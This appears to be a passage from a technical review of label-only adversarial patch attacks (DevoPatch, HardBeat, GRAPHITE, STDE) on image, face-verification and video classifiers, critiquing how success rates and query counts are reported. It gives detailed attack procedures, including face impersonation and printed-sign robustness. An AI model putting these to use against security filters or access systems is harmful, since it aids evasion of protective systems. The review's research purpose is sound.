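If the source image shows a dog and a quarter of the picture now shows a lionfish, "lionfish" is arguably a correct answer, but it still counts toward the attack success rate. In the extreme case, DevoPatch falls back on the whole target image and finds no smaller patch, so the picture is a photograph of a lionfish and the label is correct.

Suya and colleagues note that the evaluations they surveyed assume the attack leaves the true label unchanged. That is reasonable for noise too faint to see, but much less so for a large piece of another photograph. A stricter definition would let people list every label that fits the patched image. If $Y(x')$ is that set, the attack succeeds only if

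$$f(x') \notin Y(x')$$

where $f(x')$ is the model's label for the patched image.

ImageNet makes the problem worse because each photograph has one official label, even if it shows several things. Brown and colleagues argue that this trains a network to detect the most salient item in the frame, and that their patch exploits this by being more salient than any real object. The network has to output one label even when an image contains two objects. If it outputs "lionfish" rather than "dog", it may be handling the image the same way it handles an ordinary photograph of two animals.

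There are good reasons to count such results anyway. An attacker usually wants a system to miss something and doesn't care whether the label it gives instead is defensible. A picture with a visible weapon and a pasted lionfish has still got past a weapons filter. The average targeted patch also leaves about three quarters of the source image's pixels unchanged. And pasting in a picture of the target class doesn't automatically change the label, as Brown and colleagues found when they placed a toaster photograph at random positions. However, DevoPatch chooses its rectangle for each image, so the toaster result is weak evidence of how often DevoPatch's patches show a recognisable object.

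The objection is fairly weak for untargeted attacks, because plain-coloured rectangles worked almost every time. A yellow rectangle contains no second object for the model to recognise. The new label could be acceptable only if the rectangle hid the original object and left something else in view. That is possible when the object is small, but these rectangles covered only about a seventh of the picture on average, so many objects would still be at least partly visible.

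This problem is much more serious for targeted attacks, where plain colours almost always failed, so success depends on what the photograph shows. Some patches will contain a whole recognisable object, and others only a piece of background or texture that a person couldn't identify. A success with the second kind is better evidence of a fault in the model, but both count equally towards the published success rate.

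People could settle this by looking at a sample of the patched images without knowing the model's answer. For each image, they would say whether they still see the original object and whether they see one of the target class. If they see only the original, the model has clearly made an error. If they see both, the result should go in a separate column, because it matters for a weapons filter but not necessarily for a holiday photo tagger. If they see only the target object, the attack has simply replaced the subject of the picture.

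### What existing benchmarks measure

BlackboxBench, by Zheng and colleagues, addresses some of these problems, though for noise over the whole image rather than patches. It reports the success rate with the mean and median number of queries. For hard-label attacks, it also plots the size of the noise against the number of queries while keeping success at 100%. This avoids counting queries with hindsight, since a reader can pick any query budget and see how small each attack had made the noise by then. Chen and colleagues include a similar plot of average patch area for DevoPatch.

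Hard-label and score-based attacks could share one success rate if success meant fooling the model with a change below a fixed size limit before the query budget ran out. Zheng and colleagues write that such a limit no longer applies to hard-label attacks, because they start with a large change and shrink it. But an attack can start above the limit and still succeed by getting below it in time.

Zheng and colleagues rank models by how hard they are to attack, using the average number of queries divided by the success rate. This would be misleading for DevoPatch. Its success rate is always 100%, so the ratio is just the query count. In untargeted attacks, that was 1,350 for ResNet-152, 1,337 for Mixer-B and 1,314 for ViT-B. ResNet-152 would therefore rank as the hardest model to attack, although it needed the smallest patches.

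They also drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with one image per class. The average results changed little from set to set, but results for individual images varied widely. A test on 1,000 images, like Chen and colleagues' main one, can therefore give a stable average without showing what an attacker should expect on a particular image.

### A better way to report the results

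The most useful single result would be a curve of success rate against maximum patch area. The success rate $S(a,q)$ is the share of images for which the attack found a working patch no larger than $a$ within $q$ queries. Attacks that choose their own patch size and attacks with a fixed size can both appear on the same graph. Separate curves for a few query budgets, such as 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000, would show how much extra queries help.

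The average area is already contained in this curve. If every attack succeeds within the budget $Q$, then

$$\text{APA} = \int_0^1 \big(1 - S(a,Q)\big)\,da$$

which is the area above the curve. In the example with patches of 4%, 6% and 20%, no attack succeeds below 4%, one in three succeeds between 4% and 6%, and two in three between 6% and 20%. The sum is $4 + 2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 14 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 10$, the same average as before. Many different curves have the same average, which is why the average alone can't show how an attack does under a cap. The median area is easier to read off, as the cap at which half of the attacks succeed.

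The query count should include every query the attacker sends, from those that confirm the target image's label to those made after the last improvement. If the attack uses a stopping rule, researchers should choose it beforehand and apply it to every method. They should also include queries from failed attacks in the total and report the success rate beside it.

Comparing the attack with random placement on the same target image, with the same patch area and number of queries, would show how much the search itself contributes. One random try per image would be too weak a test. If 1% of positions work for an image, a single try succeeds 1% of the time, while at least one of 500 independent tries succeeds 99.3% of the time.

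For squares, researchers could replace the random tries with a complete search. DevoPatch keeps each piece of the target image in its original position, so a square of a given size is defined by the position of its corner. A square 110 pixels wide, the size used for the fixed-area attacks in the targeted test on ResNet-152, has $115^2 = 13{,}225$ possible positions in a 224 × 224 image. Trying them all would take about a quarter of the 50,000-query budget. Repeating this for each source image would give the exact share for which some square of that size works with the chosen target photograph, without an evolutionary search.

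## Can one patch fool many images?

A universal patch is harder to make than a patch for one picture, but it gives a label-only attacker a way to measure partial success. If a patch produces the target class on 12 of 100 images and a slightly changed version produces it on 15, the change was probably an improvement, even though the attacker sees only labels.

Let $S(\delta)$ be the share of the attacker's images that the model assigns to the target class when the patch $\delta$ is applied. As the patch changes, each image's label changes at a different point, so $S$ moves in many small steps.

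Each trial needs one query per image, so 50,000 queries allow only about 500 trials on 100 images. The value of $S$ is also noisy. A patch that works on half of all images will usually score between about 40% and 60% on a random set of 100. And the count can't guide the search until a patch works on at least one image, because every patch that fails on all of them scores zero.

### Earlier universal attacks with labels only

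In *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations*, Hogan and Kailkhura (2018) looked for noise that fools a model when added to any image. They scored a direction $\theta$ by how far every image has to move along it before a chosen share of them, say 90%, gets a wrong label, rather than directly by the count of fooled images. This distance changes smoothly with $\theta$, and the attacker can find it by binary search using only labels. The attack then tries small random changes to $\theta$ and moves towards those that shorten the distance.

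The paper reports high success rates with noise that is hard to see, tested on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The model was a small network with 82.5% accuracy, and the paper gives no query counts. The approach doesn't carry over directly to patches, because a patch may have any colours and so has no distance to shorten.

*Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) also builds universal noise from top-1 labels. Yu, Jeon and Hwang (2023), in *Decision-BADGE*, use the count itself. They take a batch of images, add a random change $u$ to the current noise $p$, then subtract the same change, and compute

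$$g = \frac{L(p-u) - L(p+u)}{\gamma}$$

where $L$ is the share of the batch that the model still labels correctly and $\gamma$ is a constant. If adding $u$ leaves fewer correct labels than subtracting it, $g$ is positive and the noise moves along $u$.

With one image per batch, this attack fooled a ResNet18 on 21% of CIFAR-10 test images after about 200,000 updates. With 32 images per batch, it reached 83%. Part of the gain may come from extra queries. Each update sends two queries per image, so the first run used about 400,000 queries and the second about 12.8 million.

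In another, more informative test by Yu and colleagues, the best version of the attack with real scores reached 88.2%, compared with 87.2% for the best version with labels alone. Hiding the scores therefore hardly protected the model when the attack had enough images. However, the attack used about 80 million queries in the main experiments, and they leave reducing that number to future work.

### Finding a place for the patch

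HardBeat, by Tao and colleagues, makes actual patches with 50,000 queries. It attacks one pair of classes at a time. For "frog to dog", the attacker has 100 pictures of frogs and wants a patch that makes the model label other frogs as dogs. The patch goes in the same place in every picture. This universal patch is narrower than the one by Brown and colleagues, which had to work on any object and at many positions and sizes.

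The images are 32 × 32 pixels, and the usual patch is 7 × 7, or 4.79% of the area. It has $26^2 = 676$ possible positions. Trying even one pattern at every position on all 100 images would take 67,600 queries, more than the query budget allows.

HardBeat therefore samples positions at random, with a new random pattern each time, and keeps the position with the highest attack success rate (ASR). After 70% of the trials in this stage, it tries only positions within two pixels of the best one so far. Tao and colleagues reason that a patch that works in one place usually works nearby. The search can still miss a good position if it tests that position with a poor pattern.

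HardBeat makes its random patterns by drawing each colour value uniformly between −4 and 4 and clipping it to the valid range from 0 to 1. Half of the values become exactly 0, 37.5% become exactly 1, and 12.5% fall in between. About two thirds of the pixels are therefore pure black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta. On CIFAR-10, starting patches with these extreme colours tended to have a higher ASR than patches with evenly distributed colours. The model may be less sensitive to moderate values, which are the most common in photographs.

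HardBeat then keeps the position fixed for the rest of the attack. It adds random noise to the pattern, keeps any version with a higher ASR, and passes the best one to the main search.

### Returning to earlier patches

Each round of the main search begins by choosing which patch to improve. HardBeat keeps a record of every patch it has measured. It picks one of the four best, favouring those with a higher ASR, and switches to it with probability

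$$P = \min\left(1,\ \frac{S(\delta_{\text{top}})}{S(\delta_{\text{now}})}\right)$$

where $\delta_{\text{top}}$ is the patch it picked and $\delta_{\text{now}}$ is the current one. If the current patch works on 60% of the images and the other on 45%, the probability is 75%.

Under the printed rule, HardBeat goes back nearly every time, though Tao and colleagues describe it as going back with some probability. If the current patch isn't among the best four, all four have an ASR at least as high, so $P$ is 1. $P$ can be lower only when the current patch is one of the four. The search therefore rarely continues from a bad step, which saves queries when each measurement takes 100 queries.

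In about half of the rounds, HardBeat also blends the chosen patch $\delta$ with another patch $\delta'$ from its record:

$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\delta + (1-\alpha)\,\delta'$$

The share $\alpha$ is random. For $\delta'$, HardBeat takes the patch with the highest value of

$$\frac{\cos(\delta,\delta')+1}{2}\cdot S(\delta')$$

The cosine measures how similar two patterns are. Suppose one candidate has a cosine of 0.8 and an ASR of 50%, and another has a cosine of 0.2 and an ASR of 60%. The first scores 0.45 and the second 0.36, so HardBeat blends with the first, which is more similar.

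The idea is that two similar patches that both work well often have other good patches between them. Random changes might never reach these if each small step away from $\delta$ looks worse. Similarity has limited influence because colour values from 0 to 1 can't give a negative cosine. The first factor is therefore always between 0.5 and 1, so a patch with more than twice the ASR of another always ranks higher.

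### Weighting the images

HardBeat next estimates how to change the patch. For each image $i$, it tries $b$ small random changes to the patch's pattern and uses HopSkipJump's method to estimate a direction, $d_i$, from the answers. Each answer is 1 if the change produces the target class and −1 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the average answer. Like the full version of HopSkipJump, HardBeat subtracts this average from each answer. If all $b$ answers are the same, the results are all zero, so HardBeat uses the average change instead, and reverses its sign if no change produced the target class.

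With 100 images there are 100 such directions, and many of them conflict. A change that pushes one frog towards "dog" may push another away from it, so a plain average can nearly cancel out. HardBeat scales every $d_i$ to length 1 and multiplies it by a weight that depends on $\Delta_i$, the rise in $w_i$ since the previous round:

$$a_i = \begin{cases} e^{\Delta_i} & \text{if } \Delta_i > 0\\ \ln(\Delta_i + 3) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

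If none of the changes worked on an image in the last round and half of them work now, $w_i$ has risen from −1 to 0, and the image's weight is $e^1 \approx 2.72$. An image whose $w_i$ stayed the same gets a weight of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. An image that went from half to none gets 0.69, and one that went from all to none gets 0. The patch therefore moves mainly in the directions that work for the images it is starting to fool. For "cat to dog" on CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues report an ASR of 80.1% with this estimate and 20.9% with the plain one.

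HardBeat also divides the weight by 5 when all $b$ changes work on an image, to keep images that the patch already fools from dominating. As printed, the rule applies only in the round when $w_i$ rises to 1. If $w_i$ stays at 1, $\Delta_i$ is zero and the weight goes back to 1.10. That may be why the division makes little difference. On CIFAR-10, 25 class pairs passed 50% ASR with the division and 26 without it, while 7 passed 90% with it and 5 without it.

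Adam, a standard optimiser, then updates the patch using the averaged direction. Each estimate takes $100 \times b$ queries, and the paper gives no value for $b$. If $b$ were 10, a round would take 1,000 queries plus 100 to measure the new patch, so 50,000 queries would allow about 45 rounds.

### Results on small images

Tao and colleagues tested HardBeat on two models for each of four datasets. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain everyday objects and animals, SVHN contains house numbers, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs. They made a separate patch for every pair of classes and measured its ASR on test images of the victim class. They used 100 attack images and 50,000 queries, except on GTSRB, where they used 50 and 25,000. The table shows how many pairs passed each ASR threshold for HardBeat and for a version of HopSkipJump that changes only a 7 × 7 square.

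| Dataset and model | Pairs | Over 90%, HardBeat | Over 90%, HopSkipJump | Over 50%, HardBeat | Over 50%, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 90 | 7 | 0 | 25 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 90 | 12 | 0 | 26 | 9 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 90 | 4 | 0 | 34 | 9 |
| SVHN, ResNet34 | 90 | 3 | 0 | 33 | 12 |
| STL-10, GoogLeNet | 90 | 12 | 4 | 35 | 12 |
| STL-10, DenseNet121 | 90 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 6 |
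| GTSRB, MobileNet v2 | 1,806 | 70 | 28 | 293 | 103 |
| GTSRB, ResNet50 | 1,806 | 156 | 74 | 428 | 157 |

HardBeat was clearly ahead on every model, but its success rate passed 50% for only 16% to 39% of pairs, depending on the model. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, it didn't pass 10% for 30 of the 90 pairs, and a model guessing at random among ten classes would reach 10%.

An attacker who needs one particular mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit, will usually fail, but one who is happy with any mistake has several pairs to choose from. Tao and colleagues compare these pairs to multiple vulnerabilities in a piece of software. Finding them with a full search of all 90 pairs would take 4.5 million queries. Stopping unpromising searches early would take fewer queries, since about half of the 11 pairs that eventually passed 80% on the ResNet18 were above 70% after 10,000 queries.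 But it would also miss some pairs, such as "frog to dog", which had reached only 60% after 25,000 queries and ended at 95%.

For the pairs with an ASR near zero, the random changes never produced the target class, so the search had nothing to guide it. Tao and colleagues tried guiding it with a picture of the target class, with little success. They report that a white-box attack also had a limited ASR on these pairs, but give no figures. This suggests that the attack often fails because of the model or the small patch, and that seeing the scores wouldn't help.

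Some of the rates may be slightly too high. The two STL-10 models are about 70% accurate, and Tao and colleagues don't say whether they excluded images that the models already assign to the target class without a patch. For GTSRB, they say they used fewer attack images because some classes have fewer than 100 test images, which suggests that the attack images came from the test set. If they also counted those images in the ASR, more than half of the test images in the smallest classes would be ones the search had already used. For CIFAR-10, with 1,000 test images per class, the effect would be small.

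### HardBeat against other attacks

The same paper adapts seven more attacks to this task. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18.

| Attack | Pairs over 90% | Pairs over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| HardBeat | 7 | 25 |
| Sparse-RS | 3 | 9 |
| SPSA | 1 | 5 |
| HopSkipJump | 0 | 7 |
| Random walk (MCMC) | 0 | 4 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0 | 4 |
| Bandits | 0 | 3 |
| GRAPHITE | 0 | 1 |
| SparseEvo | 0 | 0 |

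Sparse-RS, SPSA and Bandits normally use the model's scores. SPSA and Bandits estimate a gradient by adding and subtracting noise and comparing its outputs, and Bandits also reuses earlier estimates. Tao and colleagues gave all three methods only changes in the predicted label.

*Sparse-RS* produced more patches above 90% here than any other baseline, even though its patch attack almost never hit the target class when Chen and colleagues ran it with only predicted labels on single ImageNet pictures. It still accepts a change only if the loss falls, but with 100 images the loss can fall a little at a time. Hitting one of ten classes is also much easier than hitting one of 1,000. *Sparse-RS* did worse on SVHN, with no pair above 90% and 4 above 50%.

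GRAPHITE and SparseEvo did poorly for a different reason. Both start from a picture of the target class and reduce the number of pixels they take from it. When they stopped above 49 pixels, Tao and colleagues trimmed the result to 49. Without trimming, GRAPHITE's patches covered 170 pixels on average, or 17% of the image, and 6 pairs passed 50%. SparseEvo's patches covered 95 pixels, and no pair passed 50% even without trimming. GRAPHITE also used about 128,000 queries per pair, well over HardBeat's budget.

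The paper doesn't specify whether HopSkipJump was given the patch position found by HardBeat's first stage when the two attacks were compared. If HopSkipJump had to use an arbitrary position, some of HardBeat's lead comes from better placement.

### Which parts of the method matter

To see what each part of HardBeat contributes, Tao and colleagues removed three of them one at a time, again on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18.

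| Version | Pairs over 90% | Pairs over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Full HardBeat | 7 | 25 |
| Without returning to earlier patches | 7 | 20 |
| Without blending two patches | 3 | 14 |
| Without weighting the images | 2 | 9 |

The weights matter most. Without them, HardBeat does only slightly better than HopSkipJump, even though it keeps its own position search, memory and blending. So placement probably isn't the main reason for its lead. However, there are no results for a version without the position search, or for one that starts with ordinary colours and runs to the end.

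Tao and colleagues chose settings such as memory size by comparing results on the same 90 pairs. In each comparison, the value they kept has the most pairs above 90%, usually by one to three pairs. They report single runs, so these differences could be chance. If they used the same settings on the other seven models, though, this choice can't explain HardBeat's lead there.

They also varied the number of attack images while keeping the 50,000 queries.

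| Attack images | HardBeat, over 90% | HardBeat, over 50% | HopSkipJump, over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 30 | 4 | 19 | 9 |
| 50 | 3 | 22 | 9 |
| 100 | 7 | 25 | 7 |

With 10 images, the attacker can run 5,000 trials instead of 500, but the patch may work on those images and fail on others. HardBeat does better with more images, even with fewer trials. HopSkipJump stops improving after 30 images, which fits the explanation that conflicting directions cancel out when they are unweighted.

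HardBeat doesn't do this, but an attacker might be able to use 100 images with fewer queries by trying each new patch on ten of them first and dropping it if it fails on all ten. A patch that works on half of all images would fail this check only about once in 1,000 times, and each patch dropped this way would take 10 queries instead of 100.

Smaller patches did much worse. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels, or 2.4% of the image, got 13 pairs past 50%, and one of 3 × 3 pixels got only 5. Shape mattered less than size, since a strip of 3 × 16 pixels got 25 pairs past 50%, the same as the 7 × 7 square, and two separate 5 × 5 squares got 24.

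### The test on Azure and Clarifai

Tao and colleagues used Azure and Clarifai to train classifiers on the SVHN house numbers, and these were 94.8% and 89.0% accurate, respectively. They note in their conference slides that nobody had deployed these models, so the test doesn't show that a product in use is vulnerable.

The attacker had only 10 images and 240 queries per patch. Over ten pairs of digits on each service, HardBeat's success rate averaged 74% on both, while HopSkipJump's averaged 60% on Azure and 53% on Clarifai. Each rate comes from 100 test images.

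These numbers look far better than those from the local tests. All 20 patches passed 50% on the two services, while HardBeat passed 50% on fewer than 40% of pairs on the local SVHN models, with about 200 times as many queries.

The choice of pairs is the most likely explanation. Tao and colleagues don't say how they chose them, and only one pair, 0 to 4, was used on both services. On Clarifai, seven of the ten pairs have 4 as the target and the other three have 3. Ten pairs drawn at random from the 90 would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of involving only two target digits. Tao and colleagues may have chosen the pairs after a quick check of which digits each model returns easily. That would be sensible for an attacker, but 74% would then be the success rate for favourable pairs, and the query total should include the queries used for the check.

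The meaning of "query" also matters. One query is probably one image, although the paper doesn't define the term and the instructions that Tao and colleagues published with their code only set a default limit of 50,000. The best clue comes from a separate test on Clarifai with a defence that inspects incoming queries. The defence flagged 0.4% of queries for two of the pairs and 1.3% for another, which match one and three out of 240. If a query were a batch of ten images, 240 queries would contain 2,400 images, and a single flagged image would be 0.04%.

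In that case, 240 queries allow 24 trials on the ten images, including the search for a position. With 676 possible positions, HardBeat can hardly have done much optimising, so a patch of bright random colours must already have worked fairly well on these pairs. A useful control would be to paste random patches at random positions and keep the best of 24, but the paper doesn't report one.

Results for individual pairs on the services also vary a lot. In the test with the defence, Tao and colleagues attacked the same ten Clarifai pairs again, but added random noise to the attack images. The average ASR was similar, at 70%, but it rose from 76% to 97% for 7 to 4 and fell from 65% to 47% for 5 to 3.

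### Larger images

Neither Tao and colleagues nor anyone since appears to have published a test of a universal hard-label patch on an ImageNet classifier. The closest result is from *Sparse-RS*, whose score-based universal patches reached a 70.8% success rate on a VGG model. The patches were tested for ten randomly chosen target classes and had to work at random positions on images of any other class. So universal patches covering about 5% of the image can work on large images, at least when the attacker sees scores.

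Ai and colleagues tried a universal version of HardPatch, their attack on vision-language models. It ranks the tiles by their average effect on the answers across all images, then optimises the noise for all images together. It needed more queries than the single-image version and moved the answers less far towards the attacker's text. Ai and colleagues attribute this to the sensitive tiles lying in different places in different images.

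We can infer little from that result about universal patches for classifiers. In most of the experiments, the noise could change each colour value by at most 16 out of 255, while a patch may have any colours. The tiles were also ranked using the whole test set, so the attack wasn't tested only on unseen images.

HardBeat would face two problems on ImageNet, one of which is the size of the patch. A patch covering 4.79% of a 224 × 224 image measures 49 × 49 pixels and has 7,203 colour values, compared with 147 for a 7 × 7 patch. It also has 30,976 possible positions instead of 676. The attacker could reduce the number of colour values to search by looking for a 7 × 7 pattern and enlarging it.

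The more serious problem is getting the first success. With 1,000 classes, a patch of random colours will rarely produce a particular one, so $S$ would probably stay at zero and the weights wouldn't help. The obvious remedy is to start with a piece of a photograph of the target class, as DevoPatch does. This didn't help the failed pairs on small images, where a 7 × 7 crop shows almost nothing of an object, but it may work better with a 49 × 49 crop, which can show a lionfish's head.

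## Does the attack work on faces, video, printed signs and vision-language models?

DevoPatch works on face verification with almost no changes, and an attack built on the same idea works on short video clips. Printed signs and models that answer in text need a different approach, because a printed patch has to work from many angles and in changing light, and a text answer gives the attacker more information than a class label does.

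### Faces

A face-verification system compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. A neural network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. For photographs $a$ and $b$ with embeddings $e(a)$ and $e(b)$, the answer is

$$f(a,b)=\begin{cases}\text{same person} & \text{if } \cos\big(e(a),e(b)\big)>\tau\\ \text{different people} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

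where $\tau$ is a threshold. Chen and colleagues set it at the value that gave each model its highest accuracy on validation data. The cosine is a score, but a hard-label attacker sees only the yes-or-no answer.

Face verification has only two possible answers, "same person" and "different people". Only one of them can be wrong for a given pair of photographs, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. Attacks differ instead in which error they cause. In a dodging attack, both photographs show the same person, and the attacker alters one until the system answers "different people". In an impersonation attack, the photographs show different people, and the attacker wants the answer "same person".

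Chen and colleagues ran DevoPatch with its ImageNet settings on 400 pairs for dodging and 400 for impersonation, using photographs from LFW and CelebA, two public collections of faces. The patch was again a rectangle cut from a photograph, this time of another person's face. Every attack succeeded. The table gives the average patch area and number of queries up to the last improvement.

| Model and photographs | Dodging area | Queries | Impersonation area | Queries |
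|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, LFW | 11.13% | 1,016 | 12.28% | 960 |
| CosFace, LFW | 7.02% | 1,041 | 11.40% | 1,025 |
| FaceNet, LFW | 6.56% | 1,055 | 12.38% | 1,035 |
| ArcFace, CelebA | 4.71% | 1,043 | 7.48% | 993 |
| CosFace, CelebA | 2.56% | 1,042 | 4.63% | 1,080 |
| FaceNet, CelebA | 3.21% | 1,129 | 7.17% | 1,058 |

Even the largest of these averages is about half the area that DevoPatch needed for targeted attacks on ImageNet. One likely reason is that face-recognition systems usually align photographs so that the eyes and mouth fall in the same place. DevoPatch pastes the piece it cuts out in the same position, so a strip containing one person's eyes lands on the other person's eyes.

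The comparison with TPA is fairer here than on ImageNet, because Chen and colleagues gave TPA the same target photographs instead of its texture dictionary. TPA succeeded in 52.5% to 76.0% of impersonation attacks, using patches that covered slightly more area than DevoPatch's average. As on ImageNet, some of the gap comes from TPA's fixed patch area.

The contents of the patch matter less for dodging, because an attacker can easily spoil a match by covering part of the face. MPA's plain coloured rectangles also succeeded every time. Against CosFace on CelebA, they covered 2.71% of the image on average, compared with 2.56% for DevoPatch. The gap was wider against FaceNet on LFW, where MPA needed 10.46% and DevoPatch needed 6.56%.

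In the impersonation tests on CelebA, MPA made CosFace accept two different people as the same person in 59.5% of pairs, using single-colour rectangles that covered 4.82% of the image on average. This is surprising because the rectangles contain no facial features. Many of these pairs were probably close to the threshold already, so that almost any disturbance could change the decision, but Chen and colleagues don't report the similarities before the attack. On LFW, MPA succeeded against the same model in only 9.0% of pairs. The LFW results are therefore better evidence than the CelebA results that DevoPatch's success at impersonation depends on the borrowed face.

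A successful impersonation patch contains part of the impersonated person's face. The model's prediction is therefore partly reasonable, as with the pasted lionfish, but an access system that lets the attacker in has still failed.

The attack also requires an attacker to edit the photograph's pixels and submit about 1,000 versions. A person at a face-recognition lock can do neither, and many such systems stop accepting attempts after a few failures. A service that checks uploaded photographs and doesn't limit attempts would be a more realistic target. Chen and colleagues ran all their face attacks digitally on models they ran themselves, so they tested neither case.

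### Video

A video classifier assigns a label such as "surfing" to a short clip. *Efficient Decision-Based Black-Box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition*, by Kaixun Jiang and colleagues, extends DevoPatch's approach to video with an attack named STDE (spatial-temporal differential evolution). Three of DevoPatch's authors, including its lead author, also worked on STDE.

The attacker takes a target video that the model already assigns to the wanted class and copies rectangles from its frames into the corresponding frames of the source video. A patch doesn't have to appear in every frame, so STDE searches for the frames to patch, called keyframes, as well as for the rectangles.

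For a clip of 16 frames, a candidate therefore consists of 64 whole numbers, four for each frame's rectangle, and a list of 16 ones and zeros that marks the keyframes. DevoPatch needs four numbers in total. STDE ranks its candidates by

$$g(x')=\begin{cases}\|x-x'\|_0-\lambda I & \text{if } x' \text{ has the wanted label}\\ \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\|x-x'\|_0$ counts the changed pixels in all frames, $I$ is the area in which the patches of different keyframes overlap, and $\lambda$ is a weight that Jiang and colleagues set to 1. Without the overlap term, this would be DevoPatch's fitness. Jiang and colleagues added it because patches that stay in one place from frame to frame carry more meaning for a video model than scattered ones, which helps in targeted attacks.

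To make a new candidate, STDE combines the best candidate with two random ones, $i$ and $j$. If $P$ stands for the corners of the rectangles and $K$ for the list of keyframes, the mutation is

$$P_{\text{new}}=P_{\text{best}}+\gamma\,(P_i-P_j),\qquad K_{\text{new}}=K_{\text{best}}\wedge(K_i\vee K_j)$$

The rule for $P$ is the same as DevoPatch's. The rule for $K$ keeps a keyframe only if the best candidate and at least one of the random candidates have it. Suppose the best candidate's list for six frames is 110110, and the two random candidates' lists are 100010 and 000110. Between them, the random candidates have patches in frames 1, 4 and 5, so the new list is 100110, and the second frame loses its patch.

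This step can only remove keyframes. STDE then flips one randomly chosen entry of the list in untargeted attacks and two in targeted attacks, so a frame can regain its patch. It also moves each corner coordinate by at most one pixel. Jiang and colleagues call the keyframe part of the search "temporal difference". The term refers to differences between candidates, and the search doesn't compare successive frames or measure movement.

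The STDE experiments used one clip from each class of two human-action video datasets, UCF-101 (101 classes) and Kinetics-400 (400 classes). The query limit was 10,000 for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. All attacks succeeded against the three models, C3D, NL (a "non-local" network) and TPN.

| Model and dataset | Untargeted area | Queries | Targeted area | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
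| C3D, UCF-101 | 4.06% | 2,600 | 18.70% | 2,700 |
| NL, UCF-101 | 0.70% | 2,620 | 9.33% | 2,820 |
| TPN, UCF-101 | 3.64% | 2,730 | 9.41% | 2,850 |
| C3D, Kinetics-400 | 2.06% | 1,800 | 26.10% | 8,310 |
| NL, Kinetics-400 | 1.03% | 2,783 | 7.02% | 3,751 |
| TPN, Kinetics-400 | 6.14% | 2,798 | 20.00% | 3,677 |

These areas are shares of the whole clip, including frames without a patch, so they can understate how much of a patched frame is covered. The 0.70% for NL on UCF-101 amounts to $16 \times 0.70 = 11.2\%$ of a single frame, which could be one clearly visible patch in one frame or a tiny patch in all 16. In the targeted attacks on C3D with Kinetics-400, if half of the frames carried patches, each patch would cover about 52% of its frame. The main results don't list the number of keyframes, so readers can't convert these figures into areas comparable with DevoPatch's on still images.

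The keyframe search seems to help. When Jiang and colleagues searched only for the rectangles, the area was larger in 11 of the 12 comparisons. For targeted attacks on NL with Kinetics-400, it was 18.40% instead of 7.02%. That test used 32 frames per clip rather than 16, which may have given the keyframe search more frames to leave unchanged.

As with DevoPatch, STDE's 100% success rate depends heavily on the starting material. Patch-RS, which doesn't use a target video, produced the chosen class on 1% to 7% of clips, while TPA, which uses pieces of the target video as textures, did so on 52% to 83%. STDE still succeeded every time when its patches came from ten YouTube videos instead, and the patch areas were similar or smaller. With patches made of noise or plain colours, the average area in untargeted attacks grew by about 5 percentage points, and targeted attacks couldn't start because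 no initial patch produced the chosen class.

One experiment compares the searches more fairly by using similar patches for both. BSCA, an older score-based attack, disguises its patches as the viewer comments that scroll across the picture on some video sites. Jiang and colleagues ran it with labels only against C3D on UCF-101, then restricted STDE to white comments of the same kind. STDE fooled 65.3% of the clips and BSCA 59.4%, with patches covering almost the same area. (The paper's text gives the gain as 6.9 percentage points, but its table gives 5.9.) The gap is six of 101 clips, which could be chance. STDE also needed far fewer queries, 1,229 compared with 4,821 for BSCA. However, it reaches 100% only when the attacker can freely choose the size and contents of the patches.

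The models in this test received a run of consecutive frames from a random point in the video, and STDE optimised its patches for those frames. A real video service might sample a different part of the video and miss the keyframes altogether. Jiang and colleagues don't report whether their patched videos still fool a model that samples the video again.

### Printed signs

A printed patch has to fool the model in photographs that the attacker can't control. The camera may capture it from the side, at a distance, out of focus or in bright sun, and the printer may not reproduce its colours. One successful query on a digital image is weak evidence that the patch will work under these conditions.

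Feng and colleagues built these conditions into GRAPHITE's search. They create 100 simulated photographs of each candidate and count how many of them get the target label. If $T_1,\dots,T_n$ are the simulated changes, the score of a mask $M$ with colours $\delta$ is

$$R(M,\delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(T_i(x'))=t\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Feng and colleagues call this share transform-robustness. With $n=100$ it moves in steps of one percentage point, so an attacker who sees only labels can tell whether a change was an improvement. HardBeat gets the same kind of measure by counting images instead of views.

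Each simulated change turns the sign by up to 50° to either side, varies the viewing distance, shifts the edges of the crop by about 3%, brightens or darkens the picture, and may blur the patch. Measuring one candidate takes 100 queries, one for each view.

The search begins with a picture of the target sign laid over the whole of the victim sign. GRAPHITE then cuts pieces out of this overlay:

1. It removes each square of 4 × 4 pixels in turn and measures how far $R$ falls. The squares whose removal does the least harm go to the front of a list.
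2. It uses binary search to find how many squares from the front of the list it can remove together while $R$ stays at 85% or more.
3. It tries the remaining squares one at a time. It removes a square if this gives a better balance between a small mask and a high $R$, but never lets $R$ fall below 65%.
4. It keeps the mask fixed and changes the colours to raise $R$.

For the colours, GRAPHITE adds a small random change $u$, scaled by $\beta$, and estimates a gradient from

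$$\hat g=\frac{R(M,\delta+\beta u)-R(M,\delta)}{\beta}\,u$$

This difference would nearly always be zero with a single label, but $R$ averages 100 of them. Each estimate combines 10 random changes and so takes about 1,100 queries, including those for the current patch. The budget of 20,000 queries for this stage therefore allows about 18 steps. (The printed update subtracts $\hat g$, which would lower $R$. It should presumably add it.)

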